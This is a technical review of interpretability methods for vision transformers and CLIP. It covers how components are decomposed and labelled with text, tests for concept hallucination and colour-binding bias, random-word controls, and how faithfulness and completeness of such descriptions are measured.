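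Balasubramanian and colleagues found that components of these models often have no single role, so they gave each component a score for every property instead of one label. They describe a property with a few example texts. For location these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". After converting the text embeddings into perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of length 1, they compute

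$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{corr}\Big(\langle f_i(c_i), b_j\rangle,\; \Big\langle \sum_m f_m(c_m), b_j\Big\rangle\Big)$$

where the correlation runs over the pictures in ImageNet's validation set. A component scores high for location if its output along these directions rises and falls with that of the whole embedding.

Correlation doesn't measure the size of a component's contribution, so a component that supplies a hundredth of the location signal can score as high as one that supplies half. The score also depends on the example texts, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. Their animal list has seven mammals and no birds or fish.

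To check the score, they compared its rankings with those from a second measure, which is based on how closely a component's similarity to each text follows that of CLIP's own image embedding. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Ranking components for a property | Ranking properties for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
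| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

Agreement on component rankings was highest for location (0.82 to 0.91) and animals (0.77 to 0.91), and lowest for shape in DINOv2 (0.51). In four of the five models, the score worked better for finding the components for a property than for finding a component's main property. But both measures use the mapped contributions, so a flaw in the maps could affect both in the same way without lowering the correlation.

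The scores show that several components usually encode the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In DeiT, for example, a large share of the components could be used to find pictures of forests and beaches. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any property, but combinations of components encoded properties well. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined about nine components in these two models, and about three in the others, to find pictures that share one property with a given picture.

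Part of this difference arises because they split Swin into 134 components and MaxViT into 156, but the other three models into 65 each, so an average component of Swin or MaxViT supplies a smaller share of the embedding. Whatever the cause, a list that gives each head one name, like the one for CLIP's ViT-L/14, would describe these models poorly.

### Edits and heatmaps

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a test on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. In each model, they chose ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, then replaced those components' contributions with averages. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

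| Model | Worst group | Average of the four groups | Waterbirds over water | Landbirds over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |
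| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models. The gain was largest in CLIP, which started lowest, and smallest in DINOv2, which had little room to improve. Accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell in every model except Swin, slightly in some and clearly in others. These figures are not comparable with earlier Waterbirds results, because the researchers rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds.

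The results support the location scores, since the researchers chose the components using only those and the bird scores. But they did not compare the edit with removing ten random components. That control matters because random removals gained up to 10 points in CLIP's ViT-L/14, more than DeiT gained here.

The token contributions can also be used to make a heatmap for a given text, as in CLIP. On a segmentation test with ImageNet classes, these heatmaps reached a mean average precision of 83.1 for DeiT and 81.1 for DINO, compared with 78.7 and 80.8 for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. They scored 76.2 for Swin and 72.4 for MaxViT, where the only comparison was with the older GradCAM method, which scored 53.7 and 42.4.

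### Whether the words describe the model or CLIP

CompAlign trains its maps to match CLIP's embeddings, so a label could reflect CLIP's associations instead of the other model's. Suppose a DINO component responds to a kind of curved edge common on fruit. CLIP's embeddings of those pictures are close to its embedding of "fruit", so the map may send the component's output there. The label "fruit" would then fit the pictures but misdescribe what the component detects. A distinction that DINO represents but CLIP does not would get no accurate label.

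A linear map cannot add information that the model's vectors lack, and the results of Moayeri and colleagues fit this. Most of the models they mapped to CLIP were barely better than chance at recognising digits, although CLIP did better. Most also recognised colours better than the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the colour words. Neither difference would be expected if the maps had simply copied CLIP's abilities.

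Balasubramanian and colleagues used the scores to choose components that were much more relevant to one property than to any other. They then added up those components' original, unmapped contributions in the model's own embedding space and searched for images with similar sums. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, while searching with the "fabric" components returned other bags made of similar glossy material. The search itself did not use CLIP, so the researchers conclude that the components' specialization does not come from the alignment.

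These searches are good evidence that the chosen components carry different information, but weaker evidence for the wording of the labels, because the scores that selected the components still depended on CLIP. The researchers also adjusted the number of components for each picture and judged the results by eye. A stricter test would have people rate the matches without knowing the intended property.

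A label can also fit a picture without explaining the model's prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, show a picture that a classifier recognised as a cat. The single-map method of Moayeri and colleagues explained the prediction with the word "cushions". There were cushions in the picture, but they are an unlikely reason to predict a cat.

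In 2026, the same three researchers measured this problem in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. They calculated whether moving a model's embedding slightly toward a text would raise or lower the score of the predicted class, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and about 130 candidate texts for each. The table shows how often the chosen text lowered the score.

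| How the text was chosen | Supervised ViT | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Highest similarity after mapping to CLIP | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| Largest effect on the class score | 0.7% | 4.2% |

Choosing texts by similarity is better than choosing them at random, but for DINO the best-matching text worked against the prediction almost half the time. The last row is low largely because that method selects texts by the same effect that the test measures. The results apply to one map for the whole embedding, so they don't show how well CompAlign's component labels would do.

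Researchers still use linear maps to CLIP. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for instance, fits maps in both directions.

### Connecting text to self-supervised models without imitating CLIP's image encoder

A researcher can avoid CLIP by training a new text encoder for the vision model. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) kept DINOv2 fixed and trained a text encoder from scratch to match captions to its embeddings. Their method, dino.txt, adds two trainable transformer blocks on top of DINOv2 and represents a picture by its class token joined to the average of its patch tokens. It reached 81.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after 19 hours of training on 128 processors. A CLIP model trained on the same data took 110 hours to reach 79.0%.

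The new text encoder scored 4.2% lower than CLIP's on language tasks, and dino.txt was worse than SigLIP at finding pictures from captions. Jose and colleagues attribute this to keeping the vision model fixed.

dino.txt was designed for classification and segmentation, but it could also help label components. The two blocks it adds to DINOv2 are an obstacle, because they change DINOv2's output non-linearly before the comparison with text. A version without them still reached 79.8% on ImageNet. In that version, the text encoder places captions in the same space as DINOv2's output, so a researcher could compare RepDecompose's contributions with text without learning any maps. The labels would still depend on the captions used for training, but not on how CLIP represents images.

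*DINOv3* (2025) introduces the successor to DINOv2 and trains its text encoder the same way, again with two added transformer layers. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds a segmentation system on the result. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) instead keeps a text encoder fixed and fine-tunes self-supervised vision models to match captions. Labels obtained that way would describe the fine-tuned vision model, not the original.

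*Talking to DINO* (Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the vision model's vectors unchanged and trains a small non-linear network to map CLIP's text embeddings into DINOv2's patch space, using about 80,000 captioned pictures. For each caption, the training uses the attention head in DINOv2's last layer that highlights the best-fitting region. The method avoids imitating CLIP's image embeddings, although the word meanings still come from CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues had found that mapping text into the other model's space worked less well than the reverse, but they used only linear maps.

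A method can also find the components first and use text only afterward. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) train a network to describe a picture with at most 16 of 1,024 visual concepts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose. The network learns these concepts without text or class labels. It takes DINOv2's patch tokens as input, and its description must contain enough information to rebuild DINOv2's embedding of the whole picture. Each region belongs to exactly one concept, and a separate code records how the concept looks in that picture. A linear classifier trained on embeddings rebuilt from these descriptions reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's original embeddings.

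The concepts were more consistent from picture to picture than those of a method that relies on language. That method used a different vision model, so the absence of text may not be the only reason for the difference. When concepts are learned without text, a list of words doesn't determine which parts a researcher finds, but someone still has to name the parts afterwards. The concepts also describe regions of a picture, so they do not show which of DINOv2's heads or layers supplied the information.

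## Checking whether a high score for a word means the thing is in the image

CLIP was trained only to rank the right caption above the others in a batch, so a picture of a cat can match a caption about tails even when the tail is out of the frame. Yet every labelling method so far treats a vector that points toward the embedding of "tail" as evidence of a tail in the image.

### The same class with and without the part

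Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this in October 2025 for concept bottleneck models, classifiers that score a picture for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Many of these models use CLIP similarities as the scores, so a user would take a high score for "tail" to mean that the model detected a tail. A high score for something not in the picture is called a concept hallucination.

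For each test, the researchers chose a class, a part that usually goes with it, and a second class that lacks the part. One of the 29 combinations was tiger cats, tails and gondolas, and another was analogue clocks, dials and goldfish. They sampled pictures ten times per combination and measured each picture's similarity to the name of the part. The table gives average cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The last column shows how often, within the same class, the group of pictures without the part scored higher than the group with it.

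| Dataset | Class with the part | Same class without it | Other class | Group without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, the score fails half the time, as would a score with no information about the part. But other bird species score almost three points lower, so a herring gull seems to score high for "black wingtips" mostly because of its species. A threshold of 14 on CUB would accept most pictures of the right species and reject most of the others, so the detector would seem to work until someone tested it on pictures of a single species.

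The test may make CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the pictures without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. The CUB labels also come from an object detector, Grounding DINO, which can miss things. For example, one part is the brown or greyish body of a whip-poor-will, which almost any photograph of that bird would show, so some pictures in the group without the part probably do show it. The labels for the other two datasets come from existing annotations, and the failure rate on those datasets is lower but still not far from chance.

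These results concern parts and markings of an object that is in the picture. They do not show that CLIP gives a high score for "cat" to an empty sofa, or for "beach" to a car park. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is evidence that its scores for whole objects separate classes. We can therefore conclude little from the test about a head labelled with places or seasons. The test matters more for lists of words that describe one picture, such as SpLiCE's, because a word for a part may be in the list only because the whole object is in the picture.

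### CHILI: separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues also proposed a remedy, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It takes each head's heatmap for a text from the 2023 decomposition, applies a median filter against high-norm tokens, and multiplies the map by a weight. The weight is the average of the following quantity over a set of pictures with outlined parts:

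$$1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}$$

IoU is the overlap between the true outline and the region where the head's map is above its own mean. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight rises with the overlap. If $\alpha$ were 2, a head with an overlap of 0.5 on every picture would get a weight of 0.63, and a head with an overlap of 0.1 would get 0.18. The weighted maps add up to an object score. The rest of the filtered maps make up the context score, which CHILI leaves out.

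The next table compares the full score with CHILI's object score. Detection is the probability that a picture with the part scores higher than a picture of the same class without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy is how often a concept bottleneck model built on each score classifies pictures correctly.

| Dataset | Detection, full score | Detection, CHILI | Accuracy, full score (%) | Accuracy, CHILI (%) |
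|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67 | 74.34 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55 | 72.80 |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05 | 64.90 |

CHILI lowers accuracy by less than one point and improves detection on all three datasets. But even on ImageNet, where it does best, it still ranks about 40% of pairs in the wrong order. On CUB it performs almost the same as locate-then-correct, an earlier method that also looks for the responsible attention heads and scored 0.532. CHILI improved the outlines of parts in ImageNet pictures only slightly, raising mIoU from 46.17 to 47.74.

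One likely reason the gains are modest is that each head has a single weight for all concepts and images. A head that highlights the whole cat overlaps somewhat with each of the cat's parts, so it keeps some weight. An image of a cat whose tail is out of frame therefore still gets a score for "tail". Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each head has one role and ignore effects that pass through later layers.

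### When a word matches the wrong object

A text can also score high because one of its words fits something else in the picture. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a lemon next to an eggplant and asked for the lemon's colour. CLIP chose purple. They repeated the test on 494 pictures, each with two different fruits or vegetables on a white background. Choosing among five colours, CLIP was right less often than the 20% expected from guessing, and about 80% of the time it chose the other object's colour. It was almost always right when the picture had only one object.

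Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. In their explanation, CLIP treats a picture and a text as unordered collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, while "purple" accounts for some of the eggplant, which the text would otherwise leave out.

A simple example shows how cosine similarity can produce this result. Suppose the picture's embedding is the sum of a "lemon" vector and an "eggplant" vector, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that a two-word text's embedding is the sum of its word vectors. Each colour word's vector has length 1, and its dot product is 0.6 with its own object's vector and 0.1 with the other object's vector.

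| Text | Dot product with the picture | Length of the text vector | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow lemon" | 1.7 | 1.79 | 0.67 |
| "purple lemon" | 1.7 | 1.48 | 0.81 |

The dot products are equal, but "yellow lemon" scores lower because its two words point in similar directions, which makes its vector longer without matching more of the picture.

The bias depends on familiar pairings. When Yamada and colleagues generated fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. The bias also appeared in photographs and with parts of objects, such as a camera's lens. It was strongest in models trained to match images with text, and almost absent in OFA, a model trained only to generate its output step by step.

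Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that more training cannot solve this problem as long as a model represents each picture and each text by one vector and compares them by cosine. Their argument for colours and other attributes has three steps:

1. The embedding of a picture with two objects should be close to the embeddings of both objects and far from all others. The best position is the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1.
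2. An attribute such as "red" moves an object's embedding slightly toward the text embedding of "red".
3. A red car next to a black ball therefore has the embedding car + ball + red + black, up to scale. A black car next to a red ball has the same one.

They give similar arguments for spatial relations and negation. The first step of the proof assumes that an embedding is the exact sum, but an embedding can rank the right words above the wrong ones without this. Bhalla and colleagues also found that real embeddings match such sums only roughly. The proof is therefore more useful as an explanation of why CLIP does poorly on these tasks than as evidence that no such model could do them.

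In tests by Kang and colleagues, a CLIP ViT-B/16 matched colours to objects correctly 63.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 30.5% on spatial relations and 41.5% on negation, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then compared every image patch with every word fragment of the text and trained a small network on the resulting grid of similarities. This raised the three scores to 95.7%, 63.7% and 48.6%. The patches seem to hold information about which colour belongs to which object that a comparison of the final image and text vectors misses. A label such as "purple lemon" therefore needs more checking than "lemon" or "purple" alone.

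### Random words as a control

Random text can improve CLIP's zero-shot classification as much as descriptions of the classes do, so an improvement from descriptions doesn't by itself show that CLIP recognises the features they name. A method called DCLIP asks GPT-3 to describe each class and averages the image's similarity to texts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). Over eight datasets, a CLIP ViT-B/32 had an average accuracy of 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

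Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging several versions of the prompt. If CLIP were recognising the features described, scoring each class by its best-matching description should also have helped, but it lowered accuracy. Adding the descriptions to random text and a broad category such as "food" still raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, removed the class names to test the descriptions alone. On ImageNet, descriptions written by a language model gave an accuracy of 11.65%, against 0.08% for descriptions assigned to classes at random. On CUB, the figures were 3.47% and 0.43%. The meaning of the descriptions clearly matters, but they work much less well than class names.

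Ma and colleagues got better results by using labelled pictures to choose descriptions that scored higher for a class than for the classes CLIP most often confuses with it. These descriptions reached 50.10% accuracy on ImageNet and 41.53% on CUB, but CLIP had already used the class names to narrow the options to three classes. In a fairer comparison, where both sets of descriptions were used with a shortlist and the class name was included once, the chosen descriptions were more accurate by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on CUB.

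Descriptions that work well may not describe anything visible. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) examined which descriptions CLIP prefers in experiments where they beat generic templates. Of 2,550 such descriptions for flowers, 1,139 contained no information about the flower and only 512 contained visual information. For birds, 2,672 of 5,000 contained visual information, so the problem varies with the subject.

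Researchers have responded by choosing descriptions more carefully. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) uses descriptions that set a class apart from similar ones and filters out unhelpful descriptions. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) replaced a fixed prompt with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 in a system that learns new classes in stages. Performance across nine datasets was similar overall and improved on several. If random words produce the same gains, the gains are not evidence that CLIP uses the descriptions' meaning.

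### Words that miss their own pictures

A low score can also mislead. In *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) studied a CLIP ViT-L/14 on three archives of historical black-and-white photographs. For each catalogue term, they measured how tightly its photographs cluster in the joint space and how close the term's text embedding is to the cluster's centre. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

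The table shows how well CLIP found the photographs for a term, averaged over four groups of terms. The measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the ten highest-ranked results are ideal.

| Archive | Tight cluster, word close | Tight cluster, word far | Loose cluster, word close | Loose cluster, word far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German colonial | 0.144 | 0.027 | 0.126 | 0.051 |
| Catalan press | 0.233 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
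| FAIR Photos | 0.444 | 0.162 | 0.315 | 0.114 |

For terms such as "featherwork", "mineheads" and "religious holidays", CLIP groups the photographs together but places them far from the term's text embedding. In two archives, these terms did worse than terms whose photographs were both scattered and far from the text embedding. Sebastian and colleagues suggest that a few scattered photographs end up near the word by chance, whereas a tight cluster in the wrong place has none near it.

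For a researcher labelling a head or neuron, this means CLIP may represent a visual property consistently even when its usual name scores low. Neither the kind of term nor its level of detail reliably predicted which words would fail, so each word needs its own test. Words for materials had the tightest image clusters on average but the worst-placed labels. Fine-tuning more than doubled the average retrieval score, mainly by bringing words and photographs closer together. The results may differ for modern colour photographs.

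### Reading presence from the strongest tokens

A researcher can look for the patch that best matches a concept instead of giving the whole image a single score. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (December 2025), Goldberg, Stein and colleagues measured how strongly each token's vector points along a concept's direction. Many tokens that lie on a car score no higher for "car" than the background does, but a few score far higher. They call these few tokens SuperActivators, and count a concept as present if the highest token score passes a threshold.

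They explain the pattern with a simplified attention head that searches for a concept's direction and also writes along it. If two tokens' scores differ by $\Delta$, the difference after one such layer is

$$\Delta' = (1+\lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of the searching and the writing, and $V$ is an attention-weighted measure of how much the scores vary among tokens. If $\lambda\gamma V$ is 0.5, a difference of 2 becomes 3. When a few tokens already stand out, the differences among the highest scores grow fastest. After enough layers the high scores level out relative to one another, so the effect belongs to networks of limited depth.

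The table gives F1 scores for CLIP ViT-L/14. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Dataset | Average of all tokens | Class token | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.681 | 0.702 | 0.791 |
| Pascal | 0.698 | 0.746 | 0.824 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.523 | 0.499 | 0.557 |

The strongest token was the most reliable sign that a concept was present on all three datasets. However, the directions in this table came from classifiers trained on labelled pictures, not from text embeddings. Goldberg and colleagues also used labelled pictures to choose the layer and threshold for each concept. Taking the patch most similar to a word may not work, because Kang and colleagues found that the words for an object often have low similarity to the patches that contain it.

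These results also do not settle the problem with parts. Many pictures without a tail contain no animal, so a detector could do well by recognising animals rather than tails. Applying the strongest-token rule to the same-class pictures used by Kazmierczak and colleagues would test this more directly.

### Practical rules for using scores

A test of whether "tail" detects tails should compare scores within a class, such as between cats with and without a visible tail, and match the two groups for how much of the frame the cat fills. The labels must not come from CLIP's own similarities. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the use of grounding models, which locate a named thing in a picture, to annotate concepts more precisely. Someone should still check a sample by hand, since a cat whose tail the grounding model missed would end up in the group without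 tails.

Comparing an image's scores for two contrasting descriptions helps cancel what the descriptions share. "A cat with a long tail" and "a cat with a short tail" both match a cat, so the difference between their scores depends less on whether the image shows a cat than either score does. The contrast has to separate the cases being compared. Ma and colleagues point out that "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" applies to both. "A cat without a tail" is a poor contrast because CLIP handles negation badly. A test for colour should use an image with only one object, because the colour word may otherwise match a neighbouring object.

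Edited images provide the most direct test because only the part in question is supposed to change. Two studies of other vision-language models show how to prepare them. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes things such as sunglasses or ducks and shows each before-and-after pair with a mask of the changed pixels, which makes unintended edits easier to spot. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discards a pair if the object is still visible, if the edit left a substantial flaw, or if other evidence, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillight, identifies the object.

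Each removal needs a control edit, because any change to the pixels can shift the score. Suppose removing a cat's tail lowers the score for "tail" by 0.5, and replacing an equally large piece of the background lowers it by 0.4. Then only about 0.1 of the drop is evidence that CLIP used the tail.

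## Measuring how faithful and complete a decomposition is

A researcher who names head L22H8 "letters" relies on three claims: that the head's contribution and all the others add up to the image embedding, that the head's contribution can be rebuilt from the texts in its list, and that the head adds information about letters in the picture.

The parts add up to the full representation by construction, because the researcher takes them from the model's own computation. This holds even for a head that nobody can label, so it doesn't show whether a text description is good. Completeness is how much of the representation a description accounts for, such as how much of a head's contribution can be rebuilt from texts. Faithfulness is how well a description matches what the model computes and uses, such as whether a head's label fits what the head does. Both need tests, because a description can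 pass one and fail the other.

| Measure | What a good score supports | How a poor description can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The texts cover most of the variation between images | Enough directions cover any space, whatever their names |
| Cosine similarity of the rebuilt vector | The rebuilt vector points almost the same way as the original | An average shared by all images raises every score |
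| Accuracy after replacement | The rebuilt vector keeps what the task needs | An easy task needs very little |
| Match with human captions | The words fit the picture | Words can fit a picture without describing its embedding |
| User study | People find the words clear and relevant | A plausible explanation can be false |
| Rating by a language model | The words fit each other or a set of pictures | A lenient prompt accepts loose connections |
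| Ablation against random controls | The part matters more for the named ability than other parts do | The part may have other roles that nobody tested |

### Why 60 texts rebuild almost any head

Gandelsman and colleagues kept most of ViT-L/14's accuracy with 60 texts per late head, but each of these heads can only produce outputs in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional joint space. TextSpan projects every candidate text onto that subspace before choosing, so even a meaningless vector ends up in it.

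Suppose a researcher picked $m$ directions at random within the head's 64 dimensions. On average they would recover this share of a contribution $c$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{Proj}(c)\|^2}{\|c\|^2} = \frac{m}{64}$$

The average does not depend on how the head's variance is spread over the 64 dimensions.

| Random directions | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of variance recovered | 16% | 31% | 47% | 63% | 94% |

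With the projection step, 60 arbitrary directions would recover 94% of the variance, so the result for 60 texts is weak evidence about their wording. Without that step, 60 random directions in 768 dimensions would recover only about 8%.

The random control in the 2023 paper is stronger than this calculation suggests, because TextSpan chose the best vectors from 3,498 random ones. In 64 dimensions, the best of that many random vectors has a cosine of about 0.45 with any given target by chance. The sentences still beat the random vectors, and their lead at 10 and 20 texts is the best evidence for them.

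Common English words are a harder baseline, since their embeddings also come from real text. The sentences still outperform the words, but part of the advantage may come from phrasing, because most of the sentences are written like photo captions ("Image with a red color"), while the words stand alone.

Neither control shows that a list is specific to its head. A researcher could test this by rebuilding each head's output from the ten texts chosen for another head in the same layer. The head's own list should do clearly better. With 60 texts, the exchanged lists would probably do almost as well, for the reason just given.

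### What accuracy after replacement can hide

A small loss of accuracy means little unless we know how large the loss could have been. When Gentile and colleagues replaced the directions in layer 23 with versions rebuilt from words, they also plotted accuracy with all of that layer's heads set to zero, which gives a baseline for comparison. If a model scored 75% intact, 70% with the layer's heads at zero and 74% with the rebuilt directions, the loss of one point would look small, but it would be a fifth of the accuracy that the layer's heads add.

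Some tasks are too easy to measure how complete a description is. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of MIT States, a collection of pictures of objects in different conditions, and then tested it on SpLiCE's reconstructions of those embeddings. The classifier scored 0.883 on reconstructions from about 4 words per picture, 0.884 on those from 27 words, and 0.883 on the original embeddings.

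A reconstruction can be more accurate than the original embedding at zero-shot classification. With 512 words, SpLiCE's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.8%, compared with 75.0% for CLIP. Some predictions must have changed, so this improvement is a sign that the two embeddings differ.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested faithfulness measures by applying them to deliberately spoiled explanations. They used a ResNet-50 image classifier, not CLIP. They started with a perfect explanation, the model's own last layer, written as a direction and an importance for each class. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

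| Explanation | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation of class scores | Error in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |

The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over pictures. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that do not overlap. With random importances, the top class was still almost always right, but nearly everything else about the output was wrong. This explanation still got a perfect score on an older measure that ignores importances.

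The probability error is easy to compute for CLIP as well. Suppose the original embedding gives "dog" 0.70, "wolf" 0.25 and "car" 0.05, and the rebuilt one gives them 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Accuracy is unchanged, but the error is 0.2. The rebuilt embedding has lost the resemblance between dogs and wolves.

### SpLiCE's high accuracy and low cosine similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionary of 15,000 words with 15,000 random vectors and with a dictionary learned from embeddings. The words kept far more zero-shot accuracy than either. But embeddings rebuilt from words were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than those rebuilt from random vectors.

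Both results can be true because cosine similarity counts every direction equally, while classification uses only the directions in which the text embeddings of the class names differ. For example, an image embedding of (3, 4) might be compared with two classes whose text embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only the first coordinate affects the choice between them. Reconstructing the image embedding as (3, 0) gives a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the original and the right class. Reconstructing it as (−0.5, 4) gives a higher cosine similarity, 0.72, but the wrong class.

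Bhalla and colleagues reply that the missing part is non-semantic information, such as camera angle and lighting. The results fit this explanation, since random vectors can match the words in cosine similarity but not in classification accuracy.

That is probably not the whole explanation. SpLiCE's own lists include "macro shot", so words can describe at least some of what the reply calls non-semantic. Missing vocabulary also plays a part, since adding the ImageNet class names helped. In tests by Peirone and colleagues, SpLiCE's reconstructions changed most predictions of flower species, and the differences between species are certainly semantic.

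The reply also risks being circular. If "semantic" means whatever zero-shot classification uses, then anything that classification ignores is non-semantic by definition, and no result could count against the claim. Two experiments would make it testable:

- Train a classifier on the remainder alone. The researcher first refits the weights of the chosen words without SpLiCE's penalty, so that the penalty does not leave part of "dog" behind, and then subtracts the rebuilt embedding from the original. If a classifier can recognise species, counts or actions from what is left, the words missed meaningful content. Artificial embeddings made of known words plus noise would show how much the procedure itself leaks.
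- Photograph the same objects under several kinds of lighting and from several angles. If the reply is right, the remainder should change with the lighting and angle and stay much the same when only the object changes. The word lists should do the opposite.

SpLiCE adds the average image embedding back at the end, which raises every cosine score. Researchers should therefore report the cosine after subtracting the average.

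For SITH, the relevant baseline is the highest cosine similarity that its conversion from words back to a direction allows. Gentile and colleagues do this conversion by approximately reversing the projection from 1,024 numbers to 768. They don't reverse layer normalization because doing so gave worse results. A random direction would lose about a quarter of its squared length when projected and converted back, which limits its cosine similarity with the original to about 0.87 even if the words described it perfectly. Projecting each direction and converting it back without using words would show how much of the error comes from the conversion.

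### Captions and user studies

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE's words with human captions using the Hausdorff distance. This distance depends on the worst-matched word in either set, so one poorly matched word can give an otherwise good list a bad score.

Captions also describe what a person noticed, which may differ from what CLIP encoded. For example, SpLiCE lists "doll" for pictures of people in kimonos. If CLIP does associate kimonos with dolls, the word describes the embedding faithfully but matches the captions less well. Caption scores are useful for judging how well SpLiCE tags pictures, but SpLiCE's score falls when it exposes CLIP's mistakes.

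The user study in which people preferred SpLiCE's words has a similar limit. CLIP had classified all 20 pictures correctly, so a list of sensible words would look like a good explanation whether or not CLIP used those words. The study would be more informative if it included pictures that CLIP got wrong and word lists taken from other pictures of the same class. An even better test would be to have people predict CLIP's answer from the words, as participants did with the Grad-ECLIP heatmaps.

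### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of labels, but its ratings depend on the prompt. Gentile and colleagues gave a vision-language model the word list for one SITH direction and a collage of the four pictures that best match that direction. The model answered 0 for no relation, 1 for a weak relation or 2 for an identifiable one.

The prompt is lenient: it allows metaphorical, symbolic and thematic links, and instructs the model to "be imaginative". The top score requires only that two of the four pictures fit the same theme, or that one plainly shows a listed concept and the others do not contradict it.

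This leniency matters because the scores combine evidence from several pictures. If an unrelated picture had a 10% chance of seeming to fit the theme, at least two out of four would seem to fit about 5% of the time. If imaginative reading raised each picture's chance to 40%, this would happen 52% of the time.

SITH scored higher than TextSpan with the same judge. This comparison is more informative than the absolute scores because the judge's leniency applies to both methods. To interpret the absolute scores, researchers should also show the judge collages paired with the wrong lists. Lists from other directions in the same head make the hardest test, since they often share a broad theme. A forced-choice test, in which the judge picks the correct list for a collage from five options, would be even stricter. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

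The collage shows the pictures whose class token, at the head's layer, aligns most closely with the direction. Because earlier layers also contribute to that token, even a perfect match is evidence that "red" describes the direction, but weaker evidence that this head added the information about red.

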